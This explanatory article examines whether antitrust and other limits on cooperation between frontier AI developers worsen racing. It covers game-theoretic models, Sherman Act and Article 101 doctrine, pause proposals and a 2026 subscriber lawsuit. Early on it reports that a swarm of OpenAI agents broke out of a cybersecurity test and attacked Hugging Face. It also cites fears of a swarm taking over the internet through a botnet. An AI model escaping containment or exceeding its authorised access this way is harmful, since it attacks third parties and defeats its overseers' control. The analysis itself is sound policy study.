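# Would restricting cooperation between AI developers make racing and unsafe deployment worse?

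## What kinds of cooperation could be restricted, and what would a restriction change?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The organisations that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (often still called xAI), compete for customers, researchers, chips and capital. They can also cooperate by warning each other of dangerous faults, testing each other's models, building systems together, merging, or agreeing to slow development. Competition law, security rules, contracts and company policy limit some of these arrangements. Whether such limits make AI development safer or more dangerous is disputed.

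Researchers raised the subject well before it reached the courts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that competition could push AI companies to invest too little in safety, and that they might have to cooperate to avoid this. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation to see which European competition law might forbid. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) as a reason for developers to slow down together, and conceded that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging".

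### Six arrangements

- Exchanging safety or incident information: developers tell each other about faults, attacks and near misses. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group around the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.
- Testing each other's models: one developer looks for dangerous behaviour in a rival's system. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes talks on a binding contract under which each company would probe the other's commercial models and keep none of the data.
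- Joint development: developers do research or build a system together while they remain separate companies. Two of them might train one model on computing power that both supply.
- Consolidation: two or more developers become one organisation, for example when one buys another.
- Handover: one developer stops competing and gives its models, staff or computing power to another, as OpenAI promised in 2018 to do if a safety-conscious rival came close to success first.
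- Agreeing on a pace: developers accept a common limit on how fast they improve their models, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed such limits for companies in democratic countries.

These arrangements overlap. A report that a certain input makes a model misbehave is safety information, but an account of the training method that fixed the problem may also help a rival build a stronger model. The fullest form of information exchange, in which developers share all their research results as they arise, is close to joint development. Joint development can in turn become an agreement to do less. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* gives the example of European carmakers that worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the legal minimum. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for that agreement.

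Consolidation, which puts the staff, money and decisions of several organisations under one management, is different from model merging, though people often confuse the two. Model merging combines the weights of several trained models to make one model. Weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Either can happen without the other. Two developers could consolidate and go on running two unrelated models for years, and a single engineer can merge two models whose weights are public without any company changing hands. A competition authority that blocks a takeover therefore does not restrict model merging, and the technical hazards of merging weights are no argument for or against a takeover.

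### Who can restrict them

Competition authorities and courts have the widest reach. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition. Hua and Belfield write that companies can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover and can also face private claims for damages. They add that legal uncertainty alone could dissuade companies from cooperating, even where no court has ruled.

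Governments also use export and security rules to control who may receive chips, model weights or technical knowledge. People who favour cooperation between developers may also support such controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei, who wants American developers to coordinate, also backs limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model).

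Contracts and private duties can also limit cooperation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists trade secrets, intellectual property, the allocation of liability and directors' duties to shareholders among the risks of an agreement to slow down. A developer can also refuse to cooperate as a matter of its own policy, for instance by keeping its unreleased models closed to all outsiders. The testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed covered only models already on sale. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight, and such a deal would not have covered that model. An exemption from competition law would not remove any of these limits.

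### Racing, risk and equilibrium

Racing means putting resources into speed rather than safety for fear that a rival will get there first. A company that works fast because its customers want the product soon is not racing in this sense. Deployment risk is the chance that a system in use causes serious harm, whether the developer has sold it to the public or only runs it internally. The Hugging Face attack therefore falls under deployment risk, even though most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

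Uncontainable spread is a narrower danger, in which copies or actions of an AI system reach so many places that nobody can recall or stop them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. Publishing a model's weights can also lead to uncontainable spread, because the developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

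Two ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, explain why developers might race even when none of them wants to. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for anyone. Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which all parties would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

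In an example with invented numbers, two developers each choose careful or hasty work. If both are careful, each gains 3, and if both are hasty, each gains 1. If only one is hasty, it gains 4 and the careful one gains nothing. Each developer therefore gains more from haste whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, 1 rather than 0 if it is hasty). So both choose haste and gain 1 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the developers' position.

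Now suppose that a lone hasty developer gains only 2, because a disaster it caused would ruin it along with everyone else. A developer now does better to be careful if its rival is careful, gaining 3 instead of 2, but still does better to be hasty if its rival is hasty. There are two equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. Askell and colleagues express this as a comparison of expected values. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, care is worth 3*p* and haste is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so care is the better choice when *p* is above one half.

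A restriction on cooperation has very different effects in the two cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because haste is the better choice even against a rival one trusts completely. Developers can escape it only if the payoffs change, through a contract with penalties, common ownership or a law. A ban that covered only talking and testing would do no harm there. In the game with two equilibria, talking and testing may be all that the developers need, because each can raise the other's *p* above one half, and a ban could lead them to choose haste instead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find both situations in a much richer model of two firms. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium; when it is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria; when it is high, only restraint is. The payoffs of real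 developers are unknown, and much of the disagreement about cooperation is about what those payoffs are.

### The same developers, with and without the arrangement

The effect of a restriction is the difference between what the same developers would do with and without the option of a given arrangement, holding their money, chips and foreign competitors fixed. Comparing today's rivals with a single careful monopolist doesn't isolate this effect, because the monopolist's carefulness also affects the outcome. A restriction changes nothing if the developers would never have made the arrangement or would soon have broken it.

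The effect of a restriction also depends on what would replace the agreement. One developer might slow down alone, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that this achieves much less than a rule for all, because rivals slow down only partly. A government might impose the limit by law. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing legislation with speed limits, which would bind every developer without an agreement between competitors. If such a law is likely, a ban on private agreements matters less.

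Allowing AI developers to cooperate does not guarantee restraint. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan points out that under the accord each company is still as free as before to choose its speed, and as eager to use that freedom.

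An arrangement can alter how hard developers race through four channels.

The number of rivals matters because a catastrophe would hurt all of them, while each decides only its own speed. In Gan's model, each of three developers takes account of only a third of the hazard it should. If consolidation left two, each would take account of half. Gan calls the neglected part the hazard externality.

Part of the reward for speed comes from taking the prize away from someone else, and Gan calls this part the contest. A developer loses less by coming second if it has a stake in its rival's success, either because it would share in the rival's profits or because both work from the same findings.

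The gap between developers matters because a close race tempts both sides to cut corners. Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to make the collective action problem worse, while a leader far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. The same arrangement can therefore help or harm depending on who joins. For example, the third-placed developer would widen the lead by giving its computing power to the leader, but narrow it by giving that power to the runner-up.

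Developers' knowledge of each other affects whether they can trust each other's promises. Fudenberg and Koh show that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm that abandons the restraint can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. But this knowledge can also make racing worse, because a leader that learns its rival is a month behind rather than a year has a new reason to hurry.

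The entries in the table follow from how each arrangement works. They are expectations, not measurements.

| Arrangement | Number of rivals | Stake in each other's success | Gap between them | What they know of each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging safety or incident information | Same | Little change | Little change, unless the findings also improve capability | More, about faults and attacks |
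| Testing each other's models | Same | Little change | Little change | More, about the models they test |
| Joint development | Same companies, fewer separate projects | Rises between partners | Narrows between partners, may widen towards outsiders | More, about the shared work |
| Consolidation | Falls | Complete inside the new company, unchanged towards others | Widens or narrows, depending on who joins | Complete inside, unchanged outside |
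| Handover | Falls | Rises if the giver keeps a share of the gains | Widens if the leader receives, narrows if the runner-up does | The receiver learns what the giver knew |
| Agreeing on a pace | Same | Little change | Tends to stay as it is | More, if the agreement includes inspection |

Agreeing on a pace differs from other kinds of cooperation because it limits speed directly. The channels matter here mainly because they affect whether the agreement lasts. Rivals will find it easier to keep if they are few, nearly indifferent about who wins, and open to inspection.

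### Two opposing hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that a restriction prevents developers from slowing down together. On this view, developers would prefer a slower and safer race, but each would fall behind if it slowed down alone, and the law forbids the assurances they would need from one another. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 that described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, Axios reports. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Some competition lawyers doubt that the law prevents such cooperation at all. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, holds that agreements which prevent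 catastrophic risk increase output and favour competition.

This hypothesis is weakest in its premise about motives, because executives' statements that they would slow down if the law allowed it are poor evidence that they would. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied to Amodei that developers need not wait for an exemption to begin, so even those who favour slowing down disagree about how much the law prevents.

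The opposing hypothesis is that a restriction prevents collusion, concentrated power and faster joint progress. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep newcomers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that the race is dangerous but observes that the man proposing to slow it runs the company that is winning. Subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 complained that a pact "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

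Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has given one reason to rely on that individual accountability. He argues that customers will not buy a dangerous product, so developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models. The argument works best for harms that customers can see and that fall on them. Askell and colleagues had already noted that buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and that much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

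Cooperation could speed up AI development. This gets less attention than the charge that cooperating developers would form a cartel, but it may be the more serious worry for safety. Developers who combine their computing power and discoveries stop duplicating each other's work, and nothing obliges them to use the resources they save to improve safety. Gan finds that pooling findings slows everyone down, but the result is for an ideal case in which every developer publishes every result at once and nobody can get ahead. Two developers who pooled their findings to compete with a third would still have a reason to race, and the pooled findings would help them move faster.

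One can accept the first hypothesis for incident reports and the second for a pact on release dates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can accommodate safety cooperation or whether the agencies must give clearer guidance. For either kind of arrangement, the evidence that would decide between the hypotheses is how developers use their money and time once it becomes lawful. The restriction was harmful if they then move resources from speed to safety and let outsiders check, and useful if they release less, charge more or reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

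## What does competition law stop AI developers from agreeing?

Under competition law, American developers can probably exchange incident reports at little risk, but a court could find an agreement on release dates illegal whatever its purpose. Lawyers are less sure about cases in between, such as joint tests of unreleased models.

### The Sherman Act's two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it doesn't cover a developer that slows down on its own, even if it announces the decision publicly. Because nearly every business contract restrains somebody's trade, the Supreme Court has long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

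Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. They look at what the restraint does, its history and the parties' reasons for adopting it, and weigh the harm to competition against the benefit. They instead apply the per se rule to a few kinds of agreement, which Holland & Knight list as price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions. Under that rule, to establish a violation the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists, and the defendants cannot justify it by its benefits. An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to make, improve or release less than they otherwise would. If all the cement makers in a region agree to close one kiln each, buyers pay more, just as if the makers had agreed on the price.

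A joint pause fits this definition, since the developers would agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits between competitors as illegal per se. The National Collegiate Athletic Association had limited how many football games its member colleges could sell to television. The Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because a league cannot offer its product unless competing teams agree on some things, but it still struck the limits down. Developers could argue by analogy that nobody can sell safe frontier AI unless rivals accept common limits. The analogy is strained, because a college team cannot play football alone, while every developer already builds and sells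 models without its rivals' consent.

A pause would fail under the rule of reason too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ethical ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, and that members of a trade could not reopen the question. So developers would have to show that their agreement helped competition, for example because common tests let customers compare models. They could not ask a judge to weigh lives saved against competition lost. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably bars the antitrust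 agencies from such weighing too, and warns that if they did it for safety, advocates of other social goals would soon ask for the same treatment.

Felstead sees some hope that judges would be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't their customers. But a badly built bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the engineers' safety argument still failed in court.

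A private plaintiff who wins a competition lawsuit collects three times the damage suffered, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies decide not to. Felstead expects that a company's lawyers might refuse an arrangement just to avoid years of litigation, even if it would probably survive in court.

Other forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares reports of attacks, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to the threat information that companies already share in cybersecurity. Discussing model capabilities, release timing, spending on training or the pace of innovation is riskier, because competitors could use that information to coordinate what they sell. Joint testing can involve both kinds of information. If two developers test each other's unreleased models for dangerous behaviour, each also learns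 roughly how capable the other's next product is.

### Article 101 in Europe

In the European Union, Article 101, the basis of Hua and Belfield's study, has a prohibition in its first paragraph and an exemption in its third, rather than a per se rule in the American sense. One of the prohibition's examples is an agreement to limit or control "technical development", which closely describes a joint slowdown. The European carmakers mentioned above broke this rule.

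The exemption has four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must contain only necessary restrictions, and it must not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Companies assess for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions, and must prove that it does if an authority or a court asks.

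A joint testing programme could plausibly pass. A pause by all the leading developers would struggle to meet at least two of the conditions. The people it protects from a catastrophe are mostly not the customers who would wait longer for a better model, so it is uncertain whether "consumers" receive their share. And if every frontier developer takes part, they would compete little to improve the most capable models, although they could still compete on price and service. The European rule at least lets developers make their argument, whereas an American court applying the per se rule would not hear it.

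### The features that make a pause hold

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how a coordinated pause could operate. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds the parties set beforehand. Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of this scheme.

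In a voluntary pause, each developer decides for itself whether to stop, and faces only public pressure if it breaks its word. Section 1 hardly applies because there is no agreement. Felstead doubts that a voluntary pause would achieve much, citing a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands signed it, but no developer paused.

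A formal agreement among developers to stop carries the greatest risk. A court could treat it as a "naked" output restriction, meaning one that is not part of a wider joint project, and hold it illegal per se.

Another version uses a mutual auditor. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside body, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend because the developers promise each other nothing, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's model off the market. American courts disagree about comparable arrangements in other industries. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two cases about casino hotels that used a common supplier's software to set room rates. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in California, rejected a claim about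 hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived a similar claim against hotels in Atlantic City, partly because each hotel allegedly knew that its rivals also gave the supplier nonpublic data. Neither case concerned safety, but developers that all report confidential test results to one auditor would probably face the same argument.

The features that would make a pause work are also evidence against it in a competition case. A binding commitment is itself the agreement that a plaintiff must prove. Notifications are messages between competitors about their future products. Verification requires written terms precise enough for an inspector to check, and a plaintiff can use the same terms as evidence. Penalties show that the parties meant to be bound.

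How much American law harms safety depends on which of the two games described earlier developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need something like a contract with penalties, which is the kind of agreement that American law restricts most. In the game with two equilibria, it might be enough for them to pause voluntarily and exchange test results, which the law restricts less.

### From the withdrawn guidelines to the lawsuit

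In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for joint projects that the agencies considered unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, urged the agencies to issue new guidelines expressly covering AI safety research.

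In the first half of 2026, the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. They were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the research institute RAND and several policy groups asked for a passage on AI.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The staff petition followed in July. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the signatories also asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

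On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. The bill has sponsors from both parties in the House of Representatives.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. Holland & Knight divide his proposal into three steps. First, developers would give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, like the access bank supervisors have in large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other developers. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software by itself at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further with it. The companies might also limit the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI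 to improve AI. Third, undemocratic governments would join under a system of inspection. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and said that developers could begin without an exemption. His remark contradicts Amodei's request less than it seems to, because a company can let evaluators into its own offices without an agreement with its rivals, but needs one to set a common limit on computing power.

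Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they claim the four companies illegally made an agreement, largely on 12 September, that reduced the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs cite the July petition as a sign that talks had begun months earlier. Their central argument, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that competitors may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous", the same reasoning as in *Professional Engineers*.

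The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. American law has long allowed competitors to make such requests together.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that suggest an agreement and are not equally consistent with independent decisions. Three executives who endorse a fourth's essay on the day it appears might have agreed on something with him or just share his opinion. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. Legal 500 reports that federal judge Rita Lin dismissed a case in which consumers accused Google of holding back innovation in search, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Subscribers to an AI service would likewise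 need evidence that they would have had a better model without the alleged pact.

The case has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI asked to separate its part of the suit and tried to move the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused the separation. That decision leaves open whether the companies agreed to anything and whether such an agreement would be illegal.

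Officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Ferguson, the source of the term "moat-digging", doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption from competition law, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two prominent enforcers from the previous administration, also thought existing law was sufficient. Even so, according to Law360, AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for safety conversations.

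The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed at the end of September, does not provide such an exemption. Its controls and audits do not limit output. If the signatories also agreed on a pace, the president's approval would probably not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved. The Supreme Court replied that only Congress could grant immunity, through the process it had set out in statute.

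By November developers also faced the opposite complaint. Nonprofit groups had asked a California state court to freeze advanced AI development, arguing that the companies could not prevent the catastrophes their own executives predicted (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

### Does the law deter cooperation?

The claim that antitrust law deters safety work comes mostly from people who want the law changed. Anthropic has said that clarity on antitrust regulation would help determine whether and how developers can collaborate on safety standards. This is evidence of uncertainty, but the statement does not identify any project that Anthropic abandoned. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their lawyers' worries as a central reason they do not cooperate more. The article is by members of the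 Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill, and outsiders cannot check what the employees meant.

Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gave the most specific testimony. He told Congress that because of antitrust concerns, the members had not even discussed how to counter the copying of their models. He represents companies that would benefit from a change in the law, but he was describing a specific discussion that had not taken place.

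Cybersecurity offers better evidence because enforcers acknowledged the problem. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about attacks because their lawyers had warned them of antitrust trouble. The agencies published a statement saying they considered this sharing lawful, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an explicit exemption the next year. So uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage legal security cooperation. It is less clear how much the exemption helped. Just Security says it dramatically increased certainty but gives no figures on how much more companies shared afterwards.

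AI developers have already cooperated a good deal without any exemption from competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models in 2025, and later negotiated a binding contract for more such tests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceXAI does not belong to it, but competition law is unlikely to be the reason, since six of its competitors have joined. Felstead raises the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests to released models for fear of regulators. Protecting trade secrets would explain the limit equally well, since a company has commercial reasons to hide its next model from its closest rival.

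Obstacles other than competition law may also keep developers from agreeing to a pause. Felstead attributes the failure of the 2023 letter calling for one to developers' lack of trust in each other, without mentioning the law. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalry may limit cooperation, but maintains that antitrust fears are central.

The subscribers' suit gives AI developers some reason to fear that a pause agreement would get them sued. The subscribers sued within a week of a few public statements, when no federal agency had acted against the companies. But they challenged a joint slowdown, and expressly accepted that a company may slow down by itself for safety reasons.

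On this evidence, legal doubt likely slows and narrows the exchange of safety information, especially between researchers who would otherwise phone a colleague at another company. Small companies with few lawyers are probably affected most. There is much less reason to believe that developers would have agreed on a common pace by now if the law had let them. They could easily test what the law allows by describing one exact arrangement to the Department of Justice and asking for its opinion.

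### The safety-cartel objection

Opponents of an exemption fear that it would protect a cartel that restricts competition in the name of safety. A cartel needs few members, a common rule, and a way to detect and punish those who break it. A lasting pause needs the same things, so a judge could not easily tell the two apart by their structure. The members of a pause would also profit from it, because they would spend less on training, keep their competitive positions, and go on charging customers for models that improved more slowly. If they also wrote the safety standards, they could make them too expensive for newcomers to meet.

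A contributor to the Chamber's panel pointed to a "long history" of industries that set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Hanley and Rao regard the request for an exemption as a ruse, but they still propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership, so the cartel objection doesn't rule out support for talks between developers. *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Tom's Hardware, made an international version of the objection, describing Amodei's plan as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

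A joint slowdown could still be an honest safety agreement, with terms that a profit-seeking cartel would avoid. Outside auditors could publish their findings, and the pause would begin when a danger was measured and end when that danger did. Companies would still set prices separately, and newcomers could join on the same terms. Mondaq similarly advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, limit what they exchange, keep their own decisions independent and check whether the arrangement excludes anyone. The cartel objection is therefore strong against a general exemption from competition law, but weaker against one that required safeguards like these.

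### The proposed remedies

The main proposals differ in whether they would cover a joint pause and whether they would protect a company from private lawsuits.

| Proposal | Would it cover a joint pause? | Would it protect against private suits? |
|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines or safe harbours | Perhaps, by stating when the rule of reason applies | No, though a court may find them persuasive |
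| Business review letter | Only the exact conduct described, if the Department of Justice agrees | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act as it stands | No | Partly: rule of reason and single damages for joint research |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Yes, after notice to the Department of Justice | Yes, if the company proves its good faith |
| Statutory duty to stop | Yes, because the law would order it | Largely, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

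Guidelines are the quickest to write, and most of the Chamber's panel preferred some form of guidance to an exemption. One panellist said that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance when the technology changes, whereas Congress might pass a rule that soon became obsolete. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already allow more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In a business review letter, the Department of Justice tells a company how it views a specific plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow when a researcher has just found a fault that may also affect a rival's model.

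The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual loss. It would suit a joint testing programme, but companies have to set up a formal venture and notify the government, so the act does little for informal contact between researchers. It also expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow restrictions that are tied to a specific danger, limited in time and subject to review.

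The Schiff–Banks bill goes furthest among the proposals before Congress. It covers six categories of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers. Companies could share information about these risks, assist each other, and coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address a covered risk. The Department of Justice could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risk worse.

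Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely under these safeguards. But the word "exclusive" could hurt honest companies, because a developer that delays a model nearly always has commercial reasons too, such as a shortage of chips or a rival's launch date. Few pauses would qualify if judges read the word strictly, while a loose reading would allow much of what critics of a safety cartel fear. The bill had evidently not become law by October, when AI companies were still asking Congress for an exemption. In mid-November the Chamber's panel was still asking the agencies for guidance.

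If Congress required every developer to halt when a model crossed a defined threshold, developers would not need an agreement among themselves, and nobody would have to examine their motives. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June that such a law was imminent, and the legislation Amodei proposed in November would still have to pass Congress. Congress would also have to choose the threshold and appoint someone to measure it, and the developers themselves have not yet agreed on either.

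## Why would losing a stake in each other's success make rivals less careful?

A developer with a stake in a rival's success, such as shares in the rival or a promised part of its profits, loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners. If the law forbids such stakes, a risky attempt to come first becomes more attractive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this argument mathematically, and later models of AI races build on it. The model also gives a reason to restrict some cooperation, because a leader that shares its technology brings its pursuer closer.

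### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. For example, a developer with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a developer with capability 0.7 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent, when it would have been 40 percent if the first developer had won.

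Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, is how much a developer loses when a rival wins safely instead, and it needn't involve ill will. At *e* = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a mindset near the upper end, in which officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

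A shared stake lowers *e*. Suppose two companies care only about money and the winner takes the whole prize, so that *e* = 1. If they agree that the winner will pay the loser a third of the prize, losing becomes worth half as much as winning, and *e* falls to 0.5. If a court voids the agreement, *e* returns to 1.

### The lead divided by enmity

Take two developers that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, because it has to make up the whole lead by dropping precautions. Its AI would then work with a probability just under *s* − *D*, so undercutting the leader is worth at most that much. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. The follower therefore declines to undercut as long as

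(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same expression. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

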